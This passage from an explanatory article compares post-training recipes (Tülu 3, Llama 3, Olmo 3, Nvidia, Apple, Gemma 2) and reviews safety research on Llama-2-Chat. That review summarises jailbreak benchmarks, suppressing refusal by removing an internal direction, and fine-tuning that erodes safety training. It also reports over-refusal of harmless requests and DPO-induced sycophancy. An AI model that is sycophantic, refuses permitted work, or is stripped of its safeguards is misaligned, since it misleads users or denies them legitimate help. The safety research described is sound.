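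The gains from RLVR were modest. At 8 billion parameters, it raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4. At 70 billion, the GSM8K score stayed the same, probably because the model already solved 93.5% of the problems.

### Did it match Llama 3.1?

The team evaluated its models on two sets of benchmarks. It used the development set to make decisions during the project and didn't look at scores on the unseen set until the end. The table gives the average scores.

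| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 60.6 | 72.6 | 76.3 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 65.1 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 62.9 | 74.1 | 78.1 |
| Tülu 3, unseen set | 34.2 | 47.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, unseen set | 36.4 | 51.3 | – |

The 405-billion average leaves out safety and two other tests, TruthfulQA and DROP, so it isn't comparable with the other two columns.

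On the development set, Tülu 3 was behind Llama 3.1 after SFT and ahead after DPO at all three sizes. Most of the lead came from safety and AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 was ahead by 16.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.8 points on safety, but Llama 3.1 was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other ten benchmarks. Tülu 3's preference labels came from GPT-4o, so it may have learned to write answers that language models rate highly. At 405 billion parameters, the lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.5 without AlpacaEval 2.

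Luck and selection may also account for some of Tülu 3's lead. Three 70-billion-parameter SFT runs that differed only in random seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 on the development set, and the team continued from the best one. That 2.6-point spread is wider than Tülu 3's final lead of 2.1 points.

Llama 3.1 beat Tülu 3 on six of the seven unseen benchmarks at both sizes. (Llama 3.1's seven scores at 8 billion parameters average 37.4, not the 36.4 printed in the paper, so the gap there is slightly wider than reported.) The problem is clearest in maths. The 70-billion Tülu 3 model beat Llama 3.1 by 63.0 to 56.4 on MATH, which the team had used during development, but lost by 49.8 to 62.4 on DeepMind Mathematics, which it hadn't. Lambert and colleagues put this down mainly to formatting. Tülu 3 had learned to write its working in LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH calls for, and this often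 disrupted its reasoning on the other test or stopped the scoring program from finding its answer.

The unseen set wasn't neutral either. One of its benchmarks used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to judge every model's answers against those of Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, but without that benchmark Meta's 70-billion-parameter model would still lead by about four points. The Ai2 team also couldn't know whether Meta had used any of the unseen tests during development. Tülu 3 seems to have roughly matched Llama 3.1 on the skills it was trained for and fallen somewhat short elsewhere. Neither set measured which answers people preferred, which is what Meta had paid its annotators to judge.

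### The two recipes side by side

| | Llama 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT answers | Mostly model-generated, with many selected by rejection sampling | From people, GPT-4o, Claude and other models |
| Size of SFT set | Not given | 939,344 prompts |
| Preference labels | Human annotators, who could also edit answers | GPT-4o |
| Preference pairs | Not given | 271,409 to 334,302 |
| Preference training | DPO with an added SFT loss | DPO normalised for length |
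| Rounds | Six | One |
| Final stage | DPO | RLVR with PPO |

Meta's and Ai2's recipes both mix human and synthetic data, filter it heavily, and use DPO for preferences. Meta filtered by scoring individual examples for quality and difficulty, whereas the Ai2 team mostly kept or dropped whole datasets according to their effect on benchmarks. When the Ai2 team filtered individual examples more strictly, keeping only instruction-following pairs whose chosen answer passed a program's check, the IFEval score rose by just one point and the overall average fell slightly.

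Ai2 replaced the most expensive parts of the Llama 3 recipe. The final training runs for the 8-billion-parameter model, including its reward model, used about 864 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $2 per GPU-hour. The SFT, DPO and RLVR runs for the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $14,600 at the same rate. These sums exclude the experiments and GPT-4o fees, which must have cost far more than the final runs, but they are still tiny next to the $10–20 million or more that Lambert thought Meta had spent on preference data. RLVR took 60% of the 8-billion-parameter model's computing time and added 0.4 points to its average score.

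Tülu 3 reached benchmark scores similar to Meta's with one round of GPT-4o labels, but this doesn't show that Meta wasted its money on annotators. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on human preferences, so Tülu 3 used human judgement indirectly. Meta was also trying to build a model as good as GPT-4o, and it couldn't have done so just by following GPT-4o's labels.

### What didn't help

The paper has a section on methods the team tried and left out, which companies seldom publish. Two of these methods are relevant to Meta's recipe.

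The first is online DPO, which collects new preferences at every training step. The Ai2 team used a reward model as the judge, training it first on 82,000 public preference pairs and then on the team's own maths pairs. The team started with a Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO and generated 200,000 answers to maths problems. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all, and MATH scores fell.

RLVR also trains on the current model's answers, and it raised both scores. The two experiments used different algorithms, so they aren't directly comparable, but the most likely explanation for the difference is the quality of the feedback. A program can check whether an answer such as 26 is correct, while a reward model can only estimate it. New answers from the current model are of little use without reliable feedback, which is consistent with Meta's decision to buy new human comparisons for each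 round.

The team's trial of rejection sampling was closer to Meta's loop. The model generated new answers to the SFT prompts, and a reward model or a language model judged them. The losing answers could serve as the rejected answers for DPO, and the team could then repeat the whole pipeline. The team found that the gains were minimal for the compute required and that publicly available judges could struggle to pick the best answer.

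It also found that the method worked much better when the original answer was one of the candidates. This suggests the original answers, many of them by GPT-4o or Claude, were often better than anything the model produced in a handful of attempts, so rejection sampling at Ai2 often replaced a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model had no stronger model to copy from, at least none that Meta has said it used, so choosing among its own answers was one of the few ways to improve them. Meta also had a reward model trained on human comparisons of its own models' answers. Ai2's failure is therefore better evidence of what the method needs than of whether Meta was right to use it.

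Lambert and colleagues gave no figures for either trial and said they hadn't explored them in depth, so these negative results are as hard to assess as Meta's one sentence about PPO.

### From Tülu 2 to Olmo 3

Tülu 3's predecessor, Tülu 2, came out in late 2023. It trained Llama 2 base models of up to 70 billion parameters with SFT and one round of DPO, leaving out Meta's reward models, rejection sampling, PPO and repeated rounds. To see how much the data had improved since then, the Tülu 3 team trained Llama 3 base models on the old SFT mix. Switching from the old mix to the new one raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.3 to 60.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 63.6 to 72.6. These gains of about 12 and 9 points are larger than any gain from the later stages.

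Ai2 also develops the OLMo (later Olmo) models and publishes their pretraining data as well, so outsiders can follow the whole process, whereas Tülu 3 started from models that Meta had pretrained. OLMo 2, released at about the same time as Tülu 3, went through the same three stages of SFT, DPO and RLVR, with RLVR only on maths.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the three stages but changed nearly everything within them. Its Think models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, write out long reasoning before answering.

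- SFT used about 2.3 million examples, with most of the reasoning written by two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- DPO used 200,000 pairs and no judge. The chosen answer always came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion version. Tülu 3's method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning.
- Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts covering maths, code, instructions and general chat, with a language model scoring the chat answers. The team replaced PPO with a version of GRPO and dropped the KL penalty.

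Further SFT on the Qwen model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO improved it when the team paired the same kind of answer with a much poorer one. Ettinger and colleagues argued that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, so the chosen one doesn't need to be better than what the model can already write. This fits the research on best-of-N sampling, where training on winning answers alone did worse than training on both winning and losing ones.

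Reinforcement learning, the final stage, contributes much more in Olmo 3 than it did in Tülu 3. The team first trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 750 reinforcement-learning steps and later continued to 2,300. Between the two versions, its score on IFBench, a harder test of precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, its level after SFT, so the extra training erased what remained of DPO's gain.

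Developers haven't settled on the order of the stages. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. Apertus 1.5, another model with public training data, puts reinforcement learning before DPO and adds a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Meta also put reinforcement learning before DPO earlier, for Llama 4.

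Pretraining and post-training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, including about nine days for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $2.75 million, well below Lambert's estimate for Meta's preference data alone, though this figure too leaves out most of the research that led to the final run.

Because Ai2 publishes the data for every stage, other groups can run experiments on Olmo 3 that nobody outside Meta could run on Llama 3. *WildTrace* (2026), which evaluates methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, reran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the released Olmo 3 datasets, which is close to a strict replication. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement meant to please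 the user, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after RLVR. By training on parts of the DPO data separately, its researchers traced more of the increase to the pairs made from a strong and a weak model than to the pairs that GPT had judged. Dropping the judge therefore seems to have made the model more sycophantic.

### How much of this was Meta's influence?

Tülu 3 is the strongest evidence that a Llama report changed outside research. It appeared four months after the Llama 3 report and two months before DeepSeek-R1, so R1 can't explain its use of reinforcement learning. In its announcement, *Tülu 3*, Ai2 cited the Llama 3.1 report as its example of how complex post-training had become, and said that progress in fully open methods had largely stalled. The paper contrasts the small datasets and few rounds of training in most open recipes with the millions of examples and repeated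 rounds that Meta had described.

The evidence from specific details is more mixed. The team tried Meta's loop of rejection sampling and retraining, which it would have had less reason to try without Meta's reports, and took its eight-token check for leaked test questions partly from Llama 3. Neither changed the recipe much, and its main components came from elsewhere: DPO from Stanford by way of Tülu 2, the labelling method from UltraFeedback, the personas from Tencent, and RLVR from earlier work on maths and code. Ai2 would very probably have built a successor to Tülu 2 regardless of what Meta published.

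Meta's report more plausibly changed the scale and priorities of Ai2's work. In his August 2024 Interconnects post on the new standard recipe, Lambert wrote that Ai2 had begun to put far more emphasis on data and that the pace of progress had shifted immediately. He didn't say the report was the cause, but he drew the same lesson from it, noting that most of its length was about data. Meta also released the weights. Ai2 needed the base models to post-train at 405 billion parameters, and the Instruct models gave it a competitor trained from the same starting point.

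By the end of 2025, Llama 3 was no longer the target. Ettinger and colleagues listed it among several models that their smaller Instruct models had outperformed, and measured their progress against Alibaba's Qwen 3.

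## Llama-2-Chat as the standard subject of safety experiments

Reproducing Meta's recipe takes a funded team, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model runs on one good GPU. From the summer of 2023, safety researchers outside Meta used it to test attacks and defences, study how a model represents refusal, and see how well safety training survives further fine-tuning. Some of their papers had "aligned language models" in the title but covered only a few models.

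### Why researchers chose it

Researchers used Llama-2-Chat for safety experiments mainly because they could download its weights, which don't change and have no hidden filter. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) described the problems with closed models in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks on chat models. They left out the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI had not guaranteed to keep them available past June 2024. They tested Claude and Gemini through services with built-in filters that they couldn't switch off, so they couldn't tell how much of the safety came from the models themselves.

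The three sizes let researchers check whether a result depends on scale, and each chat model has a matching base model, so they can measure what post-training changed. On a test of toxic text, Touvron and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic output 24.6% of the time and the chat model 0.01%.

Other open chat models had most of these advantages, but few had had much safety training. Mazeika's team noted that Mistral's developers had used no specific safety measures and that Zephyr's had trained it only for helpfulness. Meta, by contrast, had described three stages of safety tuning and several rounds of red-teaming by more than 350 people. Over those rounds, the number of prompts an expert could write per hour that drew a violating answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

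Meta's own comparison also suggested that Llama 2-Chat was hard to push into unsafe answers. Raters judged answers to 1,351 single adversarial prompts and 623 longer adversarial conversations, and Llama 2-Chat violated the safety standards about as often as the other models or less. Touvron and colleagues warned that these standards were probably biased towards their own models. Violation rates could also mislead. Falcon, an open model from another developer, had a rate of around 4%, close to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model, but its rate was low mainly because its answers were only a sentence or two long and often unhelpful.

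### The weights and the report

Most of these experiments needed the weights and very little of the report. HarmBench explained why it included each model. It called Llama 2-Chat a "strong baseline defense" and cited Meta's account of its red-teaming. It also took one idea from the report, that some requests have both harmless and harmful uses. Meta's example was code for encrypting files, which a security developer and a ransomware author might both want. Mazeika and colleagues tried to remove such requests from their benchmark because a model that answers them hasn't clearly failed.

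They also used Meta's acceptable-use policy. To decide what counted as harmful, they had GPT-4 combine it with the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI into one summary, and wrote many of their test cases from that summary. But the benchmark does not depend on how Meta trained its reward models or chose its cutoff for unsafe answers.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), the second major benchmark, took even less from Meta's report. It organised its test cases around OpenAI's usage policies and cited Meta's report as the source of a model. The same is broadly true of XSTest.

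Many papers that cite a language model's report don't use the model. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, collected 108,514 papers that cite any of 62 language models and used a classifier to separate those that used a model from those that only mentioned it. The classifier labeled about 21% as using a model, but it missed many that did, so the true share is probably higher.

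Researchers could have run nearly all of these experiments if Meta had released the same weights with only a two-page summary, but they would have lost their explanation of why the model was hard to break. Even with the full report, they couldn't test that explanation properly, because Meta released no intermediate versions with one safety stage missing.

### The models in the benchmarks

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety papers used Llama 2-Chat, but the lists of models in the two benchmarks give some idea of how prominent it was in early 2024. The table covers text-only models.

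| Benchmark | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Llama 2-Chat (7B, 13B, 70B), Vicuna (7B, 13B), Baichuan 2 (7B, 13B), Qwen (7B, 14B, 72B), Koala (7B, 13B), Orca 2 (7B, 13B), SOLAR, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, OpenChat, Starling, Zephyr | GPT-3.5 (two versions), GPT-4 (two versions), Claude (three versions), Gemini Pro |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 2-Chat 7B, Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 |

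HarmBench has 33 models, including image models and one that its team trained, and 24 of the 33 are open. At least eight of the open models are Llama 2-Chat models or are built on Llama 2, including Vicuna, Orca 2 and the image model LLaVA 1.5. Both open models in JailbreakBench also come from Llama 2. Chao and colleagues suggested that anyone submitting a new attack include results for Vicuna and Llama 2, so that others could compare it with earlier attacks. That advice makes sense for a leaderboard, but it also keeps an old model in use.

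Mazeika and colleagues also used Llama 2-Chat to grade answers in their HarmBench benchmark. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version to classify answers as harmful or not. The fine-tuning took 15 rounds, and in each they added examples on which the model disagreed with GPT-4.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 400 of them in text. An answer counts as a failure if the model carries out the request or clearly tries to, even badly. This separates a model's willingness from its skill, which matters when comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4. The results below are for three models of the same size built on Llama 2. The last column averages HarmBench's published rates for plain requests and 15 kinds of attack.

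| 7-billion-parameter model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Average over all methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 0.8% | 8% |
| Vicuna | 24.3% | 43% |
| Orca 2 | about 39% | 45% |

The three models share the same pretraining, so most of this gap must come from what their developers did afterwards. Vicuna learned from conversations with closed models such as GPT-4, and Orca 2's developers did not explicitly train for safety. The gap is better evidence for the value of Meta's safety tuning than Meta's own tests, because outsiders chose the requests and the same grader scored every model.

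Size made little difference. The same average for Llama 2-Chat was 8% at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 10% at 70 billion. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within any of the six families they examined, and concluded that training data and methods matter far more.

Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless counterpart of a request to plan a fake charity, for instance, is a request for examples of businesses that have misused donations. Llama 2-Chat refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Some of the harmless requests are borderline, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Part of Llama 2-Chat's apparent robustness comes from its tendency to refuse requests on sensitive subjects, even harmless ones.

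Llama 2-Chat's resistance to attacks makes it an awkward model for testing defences. Attack papers have generally found that it resists more than other open models do, but that a determined attacker can still get past its training. In JailbreakBench, three of the four standard attacks succeeded on 3% of requests or fewer with no defence added. A defence can't lower those rates much, so a good one and a useless one look almost the same on this model.

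### Refusal inside the model, and after fine-tuning

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, so they need its weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, for harmful and harmless instructions. They found one direction, a particular pattern of change in those numbers, that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made a model stop refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones.

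"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models from five families, a broad sample for the time, including three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and two of Llama 3. Removing one direction from a model's activations greatly reduced refusals in all of them, so the finding doesn't depend on Meta's training methods. After this change, Meta's system prompt restored much of Llama 2-Chat's tendency to refuse, but a system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Someone who had studied only Llama 2-Chat could have wrongly concluded that system prompts are a strong protection in general.

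In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal in newer models, so the earlier claim of a single direction was too strong. Refusal still seems to have a fairly simple internal structure.

The best-known fine-tuning study is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and the researchers tested whether the model's safety training would survive this. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model on Alpaca, an instruction dataset not designed to be harmful. The share of answers rated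 most harmful rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

Qi and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service, and the share rose from about 6% to about 32%. Both companies' models became less safe in the same way, so the problem is probably not peculiar to Meta's training. The study also shows how much the matched starting point matters, because even after fine-tuning, Llama 2-Chat was safer than Vicuna and Orca 2 appear in HarmBench. The two studies used different requests and graders, however.

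### When newer models took over

Llama 3 replaced Llama 2 as a grader in safety experiments before replacing it as a test subject. Chao and colleagues compared six graders on 300 examples that three experts had labelled. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 90.3% of the time. HarmBench's grader, built on Llama 2, agreed only 78.3% of the time, partly because it marked many harmless XSTest examples as harmful. The researchers chose Llama 3 because it was as good as GPT-4 and they could keep a fixed copy, but they still used Llama 2-Chat as one of the models under test.

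Safety researchers gradually moved away from Llama 2-Chat as a test subject. *SAGE* (April 2025), a safety evaluation, still compared the Llama 2 family with Mistral and Phi-3. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (August 2025), a study of guardrails, used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, citing their popularity and low training cost. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test of AI agents, covers 12 models, including Llama 3.3 but apparently none as old as Llama 2.

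Trišović's figures fit this timing. Across all the sciences, use of models released in 2023 peaked about 18 months after release, which for Llama 2 would be January 2025. The estimate is rough, because her data stops at the end of 2025 and a 2023 model can have only three yearly counts. The time from release to peak shortened by about 27% with each later release year. A reasonable guess is that Llama 2-Chat stopped being the default between late 2024 and mid-2025, though no count of safety papers confirms it.

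It hasn't disappeared. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested it beside models that came out two years later, and it had the highest rate of safe answers under attack:

| Model | Safe answers, no attack | Safe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 97.3% | 52.0% |
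| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 54.8% | 21.7% |

### From Llama 2-Chat to "aligned models"

The results in that table are a reason not to treat Llama 2-Chat as typical. Five rows that would all count as "aligned models" range from 21.7% to 86.5%. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar spread without relying on Llama 2, with average safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. No model was among the best in all ten safety areas the paper tested.

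Some findings from the Llama 2 period have nevertheless held up. *SAGE* found no clear relation between model size and safety, which supports Mazeika's result with a partly different set of models. The Llama 3 team found that its smaller model needed a larger share of safety data. Both findings could be true if developers give small models extra safety training until they match the large ones, since outsiders only see the finished models. *SAGE* also confirmed that the Llama 2 family was the safest it tested and refused unusually often.

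Specific weaknesses carry over much less well. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) searched for harmful behaviour in four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Prompts that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Safety didn't improve steadily either. The search succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. The paper used three runs per model and describes this pattern as directional. If weaknesses transfer this poorly between one company's models, one found only in Llama 2-Chat is very weak evidence about Claude or Qwen.

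Meta's own later models also give reason not to assume that every generation of Llama is equally cautious. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest failure rate of the 12 models tested, at over 70%. This doesn't show that Meta's safety training got worse, because the test involved agents acting over several turns and the other models were newer.

Llama 2-Chat also lacks features that are now common, and results for Qwen3 suggest that one of them, a reasoning mode, matters a lot. Switching it on lowered Qwen3's rate of safe answers under attack by almost 24 points but barely changed the rate without an attack. Experiments on Llama 2-Chat could not have found this.

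Agents are a bigger gap in these experiments. Touvron and colleagues were surprised that Llama 2-Chat could use tools such as a calculator without being trained to, and they asked other researchers to red-team this ability. But their own safety training dealt with written answers, and an agent can also do harm by sending an email or deleting a file. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that nearly all of 22 models did well on basic safety but showed much higher risks when acting autonomously. So even for a current model, good results on the kind of question that Llama 2-Chat refuses are weak evidence that it would be safe as an agent.

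Researchers can learn even less from Llama 2-Chat's refusal results about users who write in Hindi or Swahili than about those who write in English. About 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text was English, and Meta's red-teamers looked only at English answers, although some of their prompts were in other languages. Touvron and colleagues called the model's abilities in other languages fragile.

The closest measurement of this problem comes from outside safety research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared each paper's models with the best public model at the time, using Epoch AI's capability index. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Roughly half of the abstracts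 drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 746 of the papers with a usable score reported test dates, and their median gap was 3.52 points. Either researchers careful enough to report test dates also choose newer models, or the dates estimated for the other papers exaggerate the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any study on a newer model, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

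A doctor who reads a study of an old model will probably underestimate what current models can do, but someone who reads a safety study of Llama 2-Chat could misjudge the risks of current models in either direction. The model refuses more than most open models and has none of the risks that come with reasoning or taking actions.

Comparing separate papers can't show how large the error is. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argued that small datasets and inconsistent methods often make safety results impossible to compare. Mazeika and colleagues had found that changing how many tokens a model may write could shift an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%. The Gemma study found that counting every non-refusal as harmful overstated success by two to three times in its main tests and by six to sixteen times when it reused prompts on another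 generation.

Running the old and new models in the same experiment, as the 2026 study of few-shot demonstrations did, is more reliable. Llama 2-Chat suits this because anyone can still run its 2023 weights.

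## Whether Meta's practice was typical of the industry

Llama 2-Chat was a poor stand-in for other companies' models. Many readers also took Meta's training recipe as a guide to other companies' recipes. They reasoned that if Meta ran six rounds of post-training, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably did something similar. That inference would be fair if the companies wanted the same kind of model, drew on the same staff and data vendors, and described much the same recipe when they published.

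### Goals, staff and vendors

OpenAI and Anthropic were closest to Meta in aiming for a frontier general assistant, but they published much less about their methods. The other companies that described their recipes in mid-2024 were mostly building something else. Apple needed models for the writing and assistant features on its devices, Google's Gemma 2 models had only 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Nvidia promoted Nemotron-4 340B partly as a source of training data for smaller models. These differences affect the recipe. For example, Google had a larger model that could write most of Gemma 2's training answers, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter model had to learn from the best of its own answers.

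It is plausible that shared staff and vendors made companies' practices similar, but this is hard to check. When Llama 2 came out, Lambert wrote that Meta's emphasis on the reward model matched rumours he had heard from friends at Anthropic and OpenAI, so some ideas were clearly spreading between companies. Annotation companies also deliver data in batches, which would push all their customers towards working in rounds. But a vendor sees the prompts and comparisons, not the training algorithm, so we can infer little from a shared vendor about whether a rival used PPO or DPO. Staff moving between companies needn't make recipes uniform either, if Taylor was right that the choice of method often depends on which researcher is in charge.

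### The reports of mid-2024

Other companies' reports are better evidence. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) came out a month before Meta's report on Llama 3, and Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* came out six days after it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) came out the same summer.

| | Llama 3 | Nemotron-4 340B | Apple | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Six | One of DPO, three of RPO | Several, number not given | Not given |
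| Preference data from people | New comparisons each round, total not given | About 10,000 examples | New comparisons each round, total not given | Amount not given |
| Synthetic data | Most of the training data | Over 98% of the training data | Maths, code and tool use, alongside human answers | Most SFT answers, written by a larger model |
| Rejection sampling | Best of 10 to 30 answers | None described | Best answer from a group of models | None described |
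| Optimiser | DPO | DPO, then RPO | DPO, a variant called IPO, and online reinforcement learning | RLHF, with an algorithm like Gemma 1.1's |

Apple's recipe is the closest to Meta's. For each batch of human comparisons, Apple sampled answers from a "committee" of its best recent models, which it had trained with different algorithms. It then retrained the reward model and trained new chat models. For rejection sampling, it drew several answers to each prompt from every model in the committee and kept the best one overall. Apple found that rejection sampling was better for teaching instruction following and writing, while methods that also learn from bad answers, such as DPO and online reinforcement learning, were better for maths. That would be a good reason to use both kinds of method, as Meta did.

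But Apple came to the opposite conclusion about online training. Meta tried PPO and settled on DPO, while Apple adopted an online algorithm called MDLOO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the others. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the first has an advantage of 0.5 and the last has one of −0.3. Apple reported that MDLOO worked better than PPO in its setting but, like Meta, published no figures for the comparison in its main account of the method.

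Nvidia's recipe resembles Meta's mainly in its use of synthetic data. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for preferences. Nvidia used the preference examples to train a reward model, which then ranked the answers in a much larger set of synthetic pairs. Nvidia also removed low-scoring dialogues from the SFT data. This differs from Meta's rejection sampling because Nvidia generated the dialogues by always taking the most probable next token, which gives only one answer per prompt.

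When Nvidia and Meta trained with DPO, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. To counter this, each team added an SFT loss on the chosen answer. Nvidia gave this loss a weight of at most 0.001 and Meta gave it 0.2, though the weights are hard to compare without knowing how each team added up the loss.

Nvidia then switched to its own method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). DPO treats every pair alike, so it keeps pushing the two answers apart even if one is only slightly better. RPO instead trains the model to match the gap between them to the gap in their reward-model scores. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.4 points higher and the chat model's implied gap has grown to 3. The DPO loss is 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training. The RPO loss is 0.58, and it falls only if the gap shrinks. All the companies in the table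 except Google described some way of handling the strength of a preference. Apple used a softer training target, which it found better than Llama 2's margin, and Meta dropped near-ties for Llama 3.

In Interconnects, Lambert counted five rounds for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nemotron, but Meta and Nvidia differed more in what a round involved than in how many they ran. Meta collected new human comparisons for each Llama 3 round. Nvidia's last three rounds each started from the previous round's model and appear to have used the same 300,000 pairs, most of them synthetic.

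Nvidia published the results of each round, which Meta didn't do for Llama 3. Its IFEval score was 61.7 after DPO, 78.2 after one round of RPO, and 79.9 after the second and third. The maths score rose slightly through the third round, while the coding score fell in the second and peaked in the third. Part of the IFEval gain probably came from training on prompts similar to the test's, since Nvidia built its instruction prompts from IFEval's own templates. Even so, most of the benefit came in the first round, so the number of rounds may be the least important detail for an outsider to copy from these reports.

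Google gave the fewest details. The Gemma 2 team used a reward model about ten times the size of the chat model and, like Meta, averaged models trained with different settings. It said its RLHF algorithm was similar to Gemma 1.1's. According to Sessa and colleagues, Google had used their best-of-N method for Gemma 1.1, so Gemma 2 probably used some version of it too.

### Lambert's "new default recipe"

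Lambert argued from the Meta, Nvidia and Apple reports, "and to some extent Gemma 2", that the industry had a new default recipe. It rested on four assumptions:

- Synthetic data can be better than human data, especially for hard tasks.
- RLHF can scale much further than instruction tuning.
- The best model takes several rounds of training and generation.
- Data filtering is the most important part of training.

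He thought Apple's report confirmed the pattern, and wrote that such agreement across the industry was rare.

The reports best support the points about data. Nvidia, Apple and Google all relied on model-written answers and described filtering them. Apple found that its models' answers matched or beat human ones in some domains, provided that a reward model guided the selection. It still collected human-written answers, and cited LIMA's finding that their quality matters more than their quantity. The evidence on rounds is weaker, for the reasons above. None of the reports really tests whether RLHF scales further than instruction tuning, which would require comparing the two at equal cost.

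The reports are only partly independent of one another. Nvidia can't have copied the Llama 3 report, and Apple almost certainly didn't have time to, so they arrived at repeated training and heavy use of synthetic data without it. But both had read the Llama 2 report. Apple compared its reward-model loss with Meta's margin, and Nvidia contrasted its reward model with the kind Meta had used. Some of the agreement therefore comes from Meta's earlier influence, and counting the four reports as four separate confirmations would overstate the evidence.

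The reports differ most in their choice of optimiser, and Meta's choice was partly about engineering. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains the use of DPO in the same paragraph as the use of a standard dense model instead of a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Meta made both choices to keep development stable and easy to scale. A company with a mature reinforcement-learning system would have had less reason to make them.

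### The companies that didn't publish

This evidence comes only from companies that published, which may differ from those that didn't. A company that sells access to its best model has more to lose by describing how it made that model. Lambert wrote in 2023 that the sharing of research was at an all-time low. He also remarked that Meta had confirmed its competitors' rumoured techniques, but the Llama 2 report could confirm only that the techniques worked, not that competitors used them.

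Lambert's evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic was mostly second-hand. He had heard that people on OpenAI's post-training team took one subject at a time and improved its data. He also passed on a rumour that OpenAI was training its next models on 50 trillion tokens of largely synthetic text. He inferred from Chatbot Arena that all the major companies gained a lot by repeating post-training, but companies can also raise their Arena scores through private testing, as Meta later did for Llama 4.

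Some first-hand evidence suggests that these companies didn't follow Meta's choice of optimiser. The reinforcement learning in OpenAI's 2024 paper on rule-based rewards is closer to Llama 2's PPO stage than to anything in Llama 3, and Google's researchers reported using an online best-of-N method for released models. So in 2024 it was probably right to infer that frontier companies collected preferences repeatedly and trained on a lot of synthetic data, but probably wrong to infer that they had given up online reinforcement learning.

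### From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-R1

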